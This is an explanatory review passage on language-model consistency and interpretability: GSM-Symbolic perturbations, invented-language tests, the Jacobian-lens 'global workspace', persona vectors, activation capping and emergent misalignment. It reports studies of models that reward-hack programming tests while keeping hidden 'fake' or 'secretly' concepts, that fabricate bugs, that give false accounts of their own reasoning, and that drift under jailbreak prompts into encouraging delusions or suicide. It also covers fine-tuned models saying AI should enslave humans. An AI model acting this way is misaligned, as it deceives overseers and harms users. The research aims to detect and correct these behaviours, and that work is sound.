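The eight models also seemed to fail for different reasons. Phi-2's drop disappeared when it wrote code and a computer did the arithmetic. Gemma 2B's disappeared when the worked examples listed the given quantities before solving the problem, which suggests it had trouble keeping track of which number belonged to which object. Only Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B seemed to depend on patterns learned from the original benchmark. Długosz and colleagues inferred this from the models' answers and did not examine their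 internal activity.

### Was the irrelevant clause irrelevant?

Apple did not release the questions with irrelevant clauses, so *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, used Claude Opus 4.6 to write new clauses and tested GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. On the full set of 945 questions, the models' accuracy fell by about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 checked the new clauses and judged only 117 of them irrelevant. On the questions with those clauses, accuracy fell by at most two percentage points, and none of the drops was distinguishable from zero.

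This was true even of GPT-4o, which Apple had tested in 2024. So the large drop may have come partly from ambiguous questions, not only from a weakness that newer models have overcome. For example, a reader told that five kiwis are unusually small may reasonably wonder whether to count them.

But the check was strict. It removed clauses such as "last month they were on sale for €12 each", which a careful reader could often ignore, so it may have discarded fair but misleading questions along with the ambiguous ones. Ambiguity doesn't explain every error in the original study. One of Apple's problems was to work out what a shopper should pay now, with the added detail that prices had been 10% lower the year before. o1-preview took 10% off the current prices and answered $261.90 instead of $291.

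### Newer models and longer reasoning

On the same 100 seed problems, *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* found that the stronger models still performed well under most changes of format and wording. Only GPT-4o mini's performance collapsed when the researchers added distracting material.

The evidence is less reassuring for harder problems. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) altered the text of problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, in 13 ways that disrupt their usual format.

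| Model | Average drop in accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52% |
| Nemotron 7B | 53% |

Claude Opus 4.6 did badly on these alterations but was barely affected by the checked irrelevant clauses. A model can therefore be stable under one kind of change and not another. The alterations are also harsher than a paraphrase, so some failures may come from difficulty reading the altered text.

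Training a model to reason at length doesn't guarantee invariance, since the Qwen3 model in the table was trained that way. In the 2024 results, the irrelevant clause lowered the score of o1-preview, an early reasoning model, by about 15 points and that of GPT-4o by about 32. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning. Running code may not help either. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5 was no more robust on GSM-Symbolic when it repeatedly wrote and ran code than when it reasoned in text.

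### Invented languages

The tests so far change the wording and keep the task the same. Another approach gives a model an abstract rule whose correct answer looks very unlike ordinary text, so familiar patterns lead to the wrong answer, as in the reversed-role test. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described rules for invented languages without giving example outputs. They tested GPT-4o, OLMo 2 32B, the base version of Llama 3 70B, and Qwen3 32B with its reasoning mode on and off, and collected 50 outputs per model for each rule.

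In one experiment, the researchers listed letter pairs that are rare in English, such as "qw". A model might use these pairs just because it had read them, so one control prompt contained the list but asked for an ordinary English story. Another prompt asked for an English story without showing the list. The table gives the median share of a story's letter pairs that were on the list, after the researchers removed extra text such as explanations.

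| Prompt | GPT-4o | OLMo 2 | Qwen3, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| English story, no list | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| English story, list shown | 0.2% | 0.6% | 2.1% |
| Story in a language built from the list | 56.6% | 70.7% | 62.9% |

Seeing the list had a small effect, and the instruction to use it had a very large one. The exception was the base Llama model, which almost never used the rare pairs under any prompt. Its results for the two prompts with the list did not differ reliably.

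In a second experiment, the models were asked to add an irrelevant verb beside each main verb. When also told that the two verbs should be unrelated in meaning, every model chose less similar pairs, even though nearby verbs in English tend to have related meanings.

In the hardest experiment, five models had to translate between two invented systems of tense endings. In the first system, "-qw" marks the past, "-jx" the present and "-kz" the future. In the second, "-jx" marks the past, "-kz" the present and "-qw" the future. A model that copied the endings would get every tense wrong. All five models came closer to the right translation than random strings did.

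In another version, the correct output consisted mainly of digits and punctuation and shared no characters with the prompt. Qwen3 with reasoning had a median score of 0.65, where 1 means a perfect match in short character sequences. The next best, GPT-4o, scored 0.06, so Qwen3 without reasoning scored no higher than that. Reasoning at length therefore greatly improved Qwen3's score on this task.

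The researchers searched eight training corpora for 19 strings from their prompts and answers. They found only one, in unrelated contexts, so the models are unlikely to have memorised the solutions. The results are good evidence against the claim that language models rely only on surface statistics, though they don't bear on Bender's separate claim about meaning.

These experiments also provide little evidence about invariance. Most rules had three differently worded prompts, but the main results combine them, which could hide cases where a model followed a rule under one wording and missed it under another. The prompts in the story experiment differed in more than the instruction to use the list. Zimmerman and colleagues did not examine the models' internal activity.

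### Why a model might become more consistent

A model that gives more consistent answers than its predecessor may have better abstract representations, or it may simply have seen more variants of the same problems in training. Mirzadeh and colleagues trained Phi-3.5 on 10,000 problems with one extra clause. This slightly improved its accuracy on new problems of that kind but lowered it on problems with two extra clauses. Training on variants can therefore improve accuracy on similar problems without producing a method that extends to harder ones.

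*Reasoning, Code, or Both?* points out that Claude Haiku 4.5 may also be stable partly because it is familiar with GSM-Symbolic, which was public before the model's training data ended. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) found no sign of such an effect in the models it tested, which were no more consistent across paraphrases of sentences from their training data than across paraphrases of unseen ones. But for all except one model, the average correlation between answers to different wordings was below 0.2. Results from models that are inconsistent on both kinds of sentence are weak evidence about what makes other models consistent.

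Longer reasoning can convert different wordings to the same form. If a model rewrites both "three boxes, each with four pens" and "3 boxes of 4 pens" as 3 × 4, the rest of its reasoning can be identical. Gemma 2B's improvement when its examples listed the given quantities fits this explanation. If the explanation is right, the abstract form is at least partly in the text the model writes, and its internal vectors for the two original questions need not be similar.

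### Similar vectors and consistent answers

If abstract representations cause invariance, a model should give the same answer to inputs it represents alike. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) compared a model's internal values with its answers on the same task. The researchers used five wordings of an instruction to ask Llama 3.2 3B to count repeated tokens, where the correct count was 10. They applied the model's output step to the vector entering layer 26, a late layer, and recorded which number got the highest score.

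| Wording | Number entering layer 26 | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 14 |
| "How many" | 10 | 10 |
| "Tally" | 8 | 10 |
| "List first" | 8 | 8 |
| "Simple" | 8 | 8 |

The first two wordings led to the same internal number but different answers. "How many" and "tally" led to different internal numbers but the same answer. Sharing an internal number was therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for consistent answers.

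This counterexample comes from one small model and one task. The highest-scoring number is also a crude summary of a vector with thousands of dimensions, so the vectors for the first two wordings could differ in some other way that later layers use. The paper concludes that whatever triggers the wrong answer of 14 arises before layer 26.

Training can test the causal claim more directly. In 2025, Alex Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied consistency training, which teaches a model to respond the same way to a prompt with and without added text that shouldn't matter. The added text might be a user's mistaken opinion or an attempt to get around the model's safety training. One method trained the model to give the altered prompt the same reply it had given to the plain one, and the other trained the model's internal vectors for the two prompts to match.

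Matching internal vectors and matching replies both made Gemini 2.5 Flash less sensitive to the added text. They worked equally well against the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken opinion, but matching replies worked better against the wrappers. Therefore, making internal vectors more alike can make behaviour more consistent, but training on replies can work as well or better without directly requiring similar vectors.

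Training a model to match its vectors also may not produce an abstract representation of the question, because the model could learn to filter out particular kinds of added text. A stricter experiment would train one model to give paraphrases the same vectors and another to give them the same answers, until both models answered paraphrases equally consistently. If the first model's answers then stayed more consistent under reordered premises or translation, which neither model had trained on, that would be evidence that the shared representation was helping.

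## Abstract features and consistent conduct in large models

Consistency training makes a model's vectors for two prompts more alike. Large models already use many of the same representations for prompts that look nothing alike, such as the same question in English and in Chinese. If one internal feature stands for a concept or character trait wherever it occurs, that feature could make a model's conduct more uniform across languages, tasks and long conversations, but it could also carry a fault from one setting into all the others.

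### One concept, several languages

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. They built a replacement model that uses 30 million sparsely active features in place of Claude's feed-forward networks. For a given prompt, they could then trace which features influenced which others, and test these links by changing the corresponding activity in Claude itself.

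In one case, they asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they grouped as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, although only 10 had enough influence to appear in all three of the simplified graphs. Lindsey and colleagues then changed one part of the computation at a time:

| Part changed | Replacement | Claude's new answer |
|---|---|---|
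| Operation | "synonym" for "opposite" | A synonym of "small", in the language of the prompt |
| Word | "hot" for "small" | The opposite of "hot", in the language of the prompt |
| Language | Another language | The original answer in the new language |

The features for "synonym" and "hot", taken from English prompts, also worked in French and Chinese. However, the synonym edit used six times the features' natural strength and had little effect below about four times, so it may have put the model in an unnatural state.

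To check whether languages commonly share features, the researchers compared paragraphs with their translations. They divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either. If 100 features are active in English, 80 in French and 60 in both, the overlap is 60 / 120 = 0.5. Overlap was highest in the middle layers. It was also higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between languages with different alphabets. This is evidence that representations become more abstract with scale, but the comparison doesn't test whether the larger model's answers agree more often across languages.

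Some features apply the same operation in very different contexts. One responds to adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. It was active for 36 + 59 and when Claude predicted the year in a citation of volume 36 of a journal. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

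When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude incorrectly said that it had carried the one. Internally, it had estimated the total and separately looked up the last digit.

### Steps and plans that stay out of the text

Claude can also use a concept that appears in neither the question nor the answer. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activated features for Texas and then for Austin. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those for naming a capital. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with features for California, the answer changed to Sacramento. They also found signs of a shortcut from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step route.

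Rhyming verse requires a longer plan. After a first line ending in "grab it", Claude wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude wrote the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" feature there changed the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. In 25 other poems, the researchers inserted "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word, and the line ended with that word 70% of the time.

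Next-token training can therefore produce a plan that lasts for a whole line, but these studies don't show how often this happens. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. The method also can't explain why attention moves information to one place rather than another, and that movement was a crucial step in the antonym task.

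### The Jacobian lens

A year later, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) introduced a method that doesn't require tracing a new graph for every prompt. They used it to look for concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does.

Their Jacobian lens measures how a tiny change to the residual stream in one layer would affect the final layer, at the same token and at later ones. In a single prompt, much of this effect depends on the context. The researchers therefore averaged it over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix $J_\ell$ for each layer $\ell$. To read a vector $h_\ell$, they multiply it by this matrix and apply the model's usual output step:

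$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

where $W_U$ is the model's output matrix and "norm" adjusts the vector's scale. The highest-scoring tokens are the words that the vector tends to make the model say.

In a toy model with two numbers per vector, suppose the output step scores "spider" by the first number and "ant" by the second. A middle layer contains the vector (1, 4), and the later layers on average reverse the order of the two numbers. Leaving out the adjustment of scale,

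$$\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\4\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}4\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

so "spider" scores 4 and "ant" scores 1. An older method, the logit lens, applies the output step directly to the middle layer and would wrongly rank "ant" first. To swap the two concepts, the researchers exchange their coordinates and leave the rest of the vector unchanged. Here (1, 4) becomes (4, 1), and the lens now reads "ant".

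In the middle layers, about 25 of these directions are typically active at once, and they account for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's vectors. Gurnee and colleagues compare them to a global workspace. In the neuroscience theory of that name, the brain does most of its processing in separate specialised systems and makes a small selection of the results available to all of them. The researchers take no position on whether the model has experiences.

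### Report, control and reasoning

The first test was whether these directions determine what a model reports. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to think of a sport and name it. "Soccer" appeared in the lens before the model answered, and swapping it for "rugby" made the model answer "Rugby". This result partly follows from the method, because the lens finds directions by their effect on words. The researchers therefore also split each ordinary concept vector into a part made of lens directions and a remainder. The first part contained only 6–7% of the variation, but swapping it brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder.

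Instructions can also change what appears in the lens. When the model was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting, "orange" appeared. A concept was most prominent when the model was told to think about it, less prominent when it was told to ignore it, and least prominent when the instructions didn't mention it.

Reasoning is a stronger test because the concept never has to appear in the output. When asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the model internally represented "spider". Swapping that representation for "ant" changed its answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, swapping the middle step for a random alternative produced the answer that matched the alternative in 54% of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

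A workspace should also make the same concept available for many purposes. Replacing "France" with "China" in this way changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. But in a wider test with countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 swaps produced the expected answer, rising to 101 when the swaps were made at double strength. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present before the swap. The model may handle these concepts elsewhere, or store them in directions that don't match a single token.

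The same readable representation can control one behaviour and have no effect on another within the same model. In a test with Spanish passages, the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the workspace. The model then named French as the language of the passage and Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it, but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. "Spanish" had been about equally readable in both kinds of task.

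### What fails without the workspace

To see what depends on the workspace as a whole, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest lens directions at every token across a range of layers. They left out any direction for a word that the model was about to say, since removing those could simply have blocked the answer. The strongest version of the edit divided the tasks roughly as follows:

| Almost unaffected | Worse than the smaller Haiku 4.5 |
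|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions | Two-step factual questions |
| Finding an answer in a given passage | Summaries |
| Judging whether a text is positive or negative | Translation |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | Analogies and sonnets |

The model remained fluent, but its predictions relied less on what the particular context implied. Its performance on mathematics problems also fell much less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. Gurnee and colleagues think writing out the steps reduces the model's need to hold them internally, much as notes allowed small transformers to generate a tree-structured language.

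The workspace seems too small to keep a long text coherent by itself. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six earlier words were visible in the lens at any point. In lists grouped by category, the old category disappeared within a few words after a new one began. Attention can still retrieve this information from earlier tokens, but the model has to retrieve the right part at the right time.

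The lens can identify only concepts that fit in one token, and some of its readings make no sense to the researchers. It also lists concepts without showing which concept fills which role.

### Tests on open models

*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, an outside review that Anthropic invited, includes a replication on Qwen 3.6 27B. The results were mixed:

| Test | Result on Qwen |
|---|---|
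| Changing what the model reports | Weak effect in the expected direction |
| Holding a concept in mind on request | Moderate success |
| Shared concepts across languages | Replicated, including the interventions |
| Two-step factual questions | Some effect, but swapping the answer itself always worked better |
| Planning rhymes | Failed |
| Multi-step arithmetic | Failed |

The result for two-step questions could have a simpler explanation. If the directions for "France" and "Paris" overlap, swapping "France" could change the answer even if the model doesn't use the country as a separate step. In Claude, swapping the middle step worked in earlier layers than swapping the answer did, which is hard to explain by overlap alone. The reviewer thinks the questions given to Qwen may have been too easy to show this difference, and that the two failures could be due to experimental error or a weaker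 model.

The reviewer still finds strong evidence that models have a working memory for intermediate results, and considers the lens a rough way to read it. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (Molinari and Bettineschi, 2026) also offers some support from another open model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Swapping two lens directions changed how the model decoded a hidden signal, while swapping random pairs did not.

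### Training a model on what it would say

If a model reasons with concepts it is ready to express, then changing what it would say about a situation should also change how it acts. Gurnee and colleagues tested this on Claude Haiku 4.5. They interrupted 10,000 partly finished tasks with a question, such as what the most honest next step would be. They then trained the model only on answers to these questions, basing the answers on Anthropic's written principles for Claude. Afterwards, they tested the model without asking it to reflect.

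The table gives average dishonesty scores from 0 to 1. The last column gives the scores when the researchers removed lens directions for words such as "ethical" and "honestly", which had become more active after training.

| Test | Before training | After training | After training, directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting on a bug that the agent had itself fabricated | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
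| Playing a role with a hidden instruction to deceive | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

In the first test, removing the same directions from the untrained model had no effect, so nearly all of the improvement depended on what training had added. The second result is less clear because removing them also raised the untrained model's score from 0.38 to 0.48.

This result is some of the best evidence that an abstract representation can improve conduct in situations where training never demonstrated it. But the reflections described honest behaviour, so the improvement is not a complete surprise. Another language model graded the answers, and the first test had only 27 cases. The reviewer liked the technique but thought that several other theories of how language models work would predict the same result.

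### Directions for character traits

Honesty is one of many traits that a model may represent in a general form. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues described a way to find directions for traits, which they called persona vectors. A language model used a description of each trait to write some instructions that encourage the trait and others that discourage it. The researchers then took the difference-of-means direction between the answers given under the two sets of instructions. They did this for several traits, including sycophancy, malice and a tendency to make things up.

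Steering along these directions changed the matching behaviour. How far a model moved along them during fine-tuning also predicted how strongly it would show the trait afterwards. Steering a model away from a bad trait after training could lower its score on a general knowledge test. Adding the bad direction during fine-tuning and removing it afterwards worked better. Because the direction was already supplied, there was less pressure during training for the model's own weights to shift that way.

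*The Assistant Axis* (2026) studies a model's usual assistant character as a whole rather than a single trait, using a direction that separates this character from others the model can play. The paper traces drift away from the assistant to three common causes: a single prompt designed to break the model's rules, a user who slowly escalates over a long conversation, and a conversation whose subject causes drift without anyone intending it. After drifting, models reinforced delusions, supported social isolation and encouraged suicidal thoughts.

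To limit the drift, the researchers used activation capping, which changes a vector only if it falls too far from the assistant's end of the axis. For an axis $v$ of length 1 and a threshold $\tau$, the edit amounts to

$$h' = h + \max(0,\ \tau - h \cdot v)\,v$$

If the axis is (1, 0) and the threshold is 2, the vector (0.5, 3) becomes (2, 3) and (4, 3) stays the same, whereas ordinary steering would change both.

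When the researchers replayed the harmful conversations with capping, the model stayed closer to the assistant persona and behaved better. But the replays used the same user messages, and a real user might have responded differently to the better answers. According to Anthropic's public summary, capping roughly halved harmful responses to prompts that exploit role-play while largely preserving scores on capability benchmarks. These benchmarks may not detect other losses, such as a reduced ability to write a convincing villain when a user wants one.

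A model may also represent a departure from its usual character without correcting it. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 conversations in which an assistant had gradually drifted. "Fictional" and "disclaimer" often ranked high in the lens at the start of the model's next turn, but not when the model was acting as Claude. In another test, they made the model begin an answer by choosing an option it had previously rejected. "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens, yet the model still defended the option in 88% of cases. The taxi model could also represent the right position and still make a wrong turn.

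### How a narrow fault spreads

A change to a general trait can also cause bad behaviour across many contexts. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied insecure code without warning the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the resulting model gave harmful answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

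In a control experiment, the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was just as insecure, but training on it did not have the same broad effect. In the main experiment, the model therefore seems to have generalised from what the examples implied about the assistant's character, and not only from the code. This kind of abstraction would be welcome if the examples were good.

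Later in 2025, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used sparse autoencoders to look for the cause. They found a feature that had been active on quotations from morally questionable characters and became more active after harmful fine-tuning. Strengthening it made an ordinary model misbehave, and suppressing it improved a misaligned one. Further training on a few hundred good examples largely restored the misaligned model's behaviour, even when those examples covered a different subject from the harmful ones.

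Some evidence helps explain why training produces the broad fault instead of a narrow one. In 2025, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned models on bad medical advice. To confine the damage to medicine, they had to penalise changes to the models' answers on other subjects. Without the penalty, training favoured the general fault, which fitted the examples with a smaller change to the model. Adjusting a trait that already influences many answers may be easier than learning a rule that applies to only one subject.

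But neither misconduct nor its correction always spreads to every situation. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues had given documents describing how to exploit flaws in programming tests, and had then trained to exploit them. The model also began to misbehave in ways that training had never targeted. Safety training then corrected its behaviour in ordinary conversation, but not when it worked as a programming agent.

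Words such as "fake" and "secretly" appeared in the lens at the start of this model's replies to routine programming requests. They appeared even when the model had read the documents but not yet practised the exploits, and safety training only partly reduced them. They did not appear on requests unrelated to programming, so a test limited to conversation would have made the safety training seem completely effective.

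These results suggest that abstraction alone does not make behaviour stable. A shared feature can make conduct more uniform, but whether that conduct is good depends on what the model learns to associate with the feature during training. A developer who relies on good traits spreading also has to expect that a small amount of bad data could affect behaviour on other subjects.

### Consistent errors and scattered ones

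Average accuracy can hide inconsistency between runs as well as between wordings. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) separates a model's consistent errors from those that vary from run to run:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias measures a tendency towards a particular wrong answer, and variance measures how much the answer changes between runs. The paper defines error-incoherence as the share of the total error that comes from variance.

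Suppose two models each answer ten multiple-choice questions many times, and both are right 60% of the time. The first always gets the same six questions right and always gives the same wrong answers to the other four. The second chooses the right answer to every question in 60% of runs and one particular wrong answer in the other 40%. If the chosen option counts as 1 and the others as 0, the average squared errors are:

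| Model | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same answers | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0% |
| Answers vary between runs | 0.32 | 0.48 | 60% |

In safety terms, the first kind of failure resembles a system that steadily pursues the wrong goal, while the second resembles an industrial accident. Taking a majority vote over repeated attempts would also help the second model more, because the vote would usually be right.

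In the experiments, when models reasoned for longer, variance made up a larger share of their error, even on tasks of similar difficulty. Setting a larger reasoning budget reduced incoherence somewhat, but by less than it rose when a model happened to reason for unusually long. Longer reasoning therefore does not guarantee steadier behaviour, although it can make answers more accurate.

Larger models tended to be more coherent on easy questions, but on harder ones they were often no more coherent, or even less so. In an artificial task where the researchers could vary model size directly, variance came to account for most of the remaining error as models grew.

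A large model can be more stable than a small one even if variance makes up a larger share of its error. Suppose the small model has a squared bias of 0.60 and a variance of 0.30, and the large one has 0.08 and 0.12. The large model's variance is less than half the small model's, but incoherence, the share of error due to variance, rises from 33% to 60% because squared bias falls even faster.

The split also describes behaviour without identifying its cause. If a misaligned model gives a harmful answer to a question in 20% of runs and the same good answer in the rest, its squared bias is 0.08 and its variance is 0.32. Variance is therefore 80% of the error and counts as incoherence, even if a single persistent feature inside the model produces every harmful answer.
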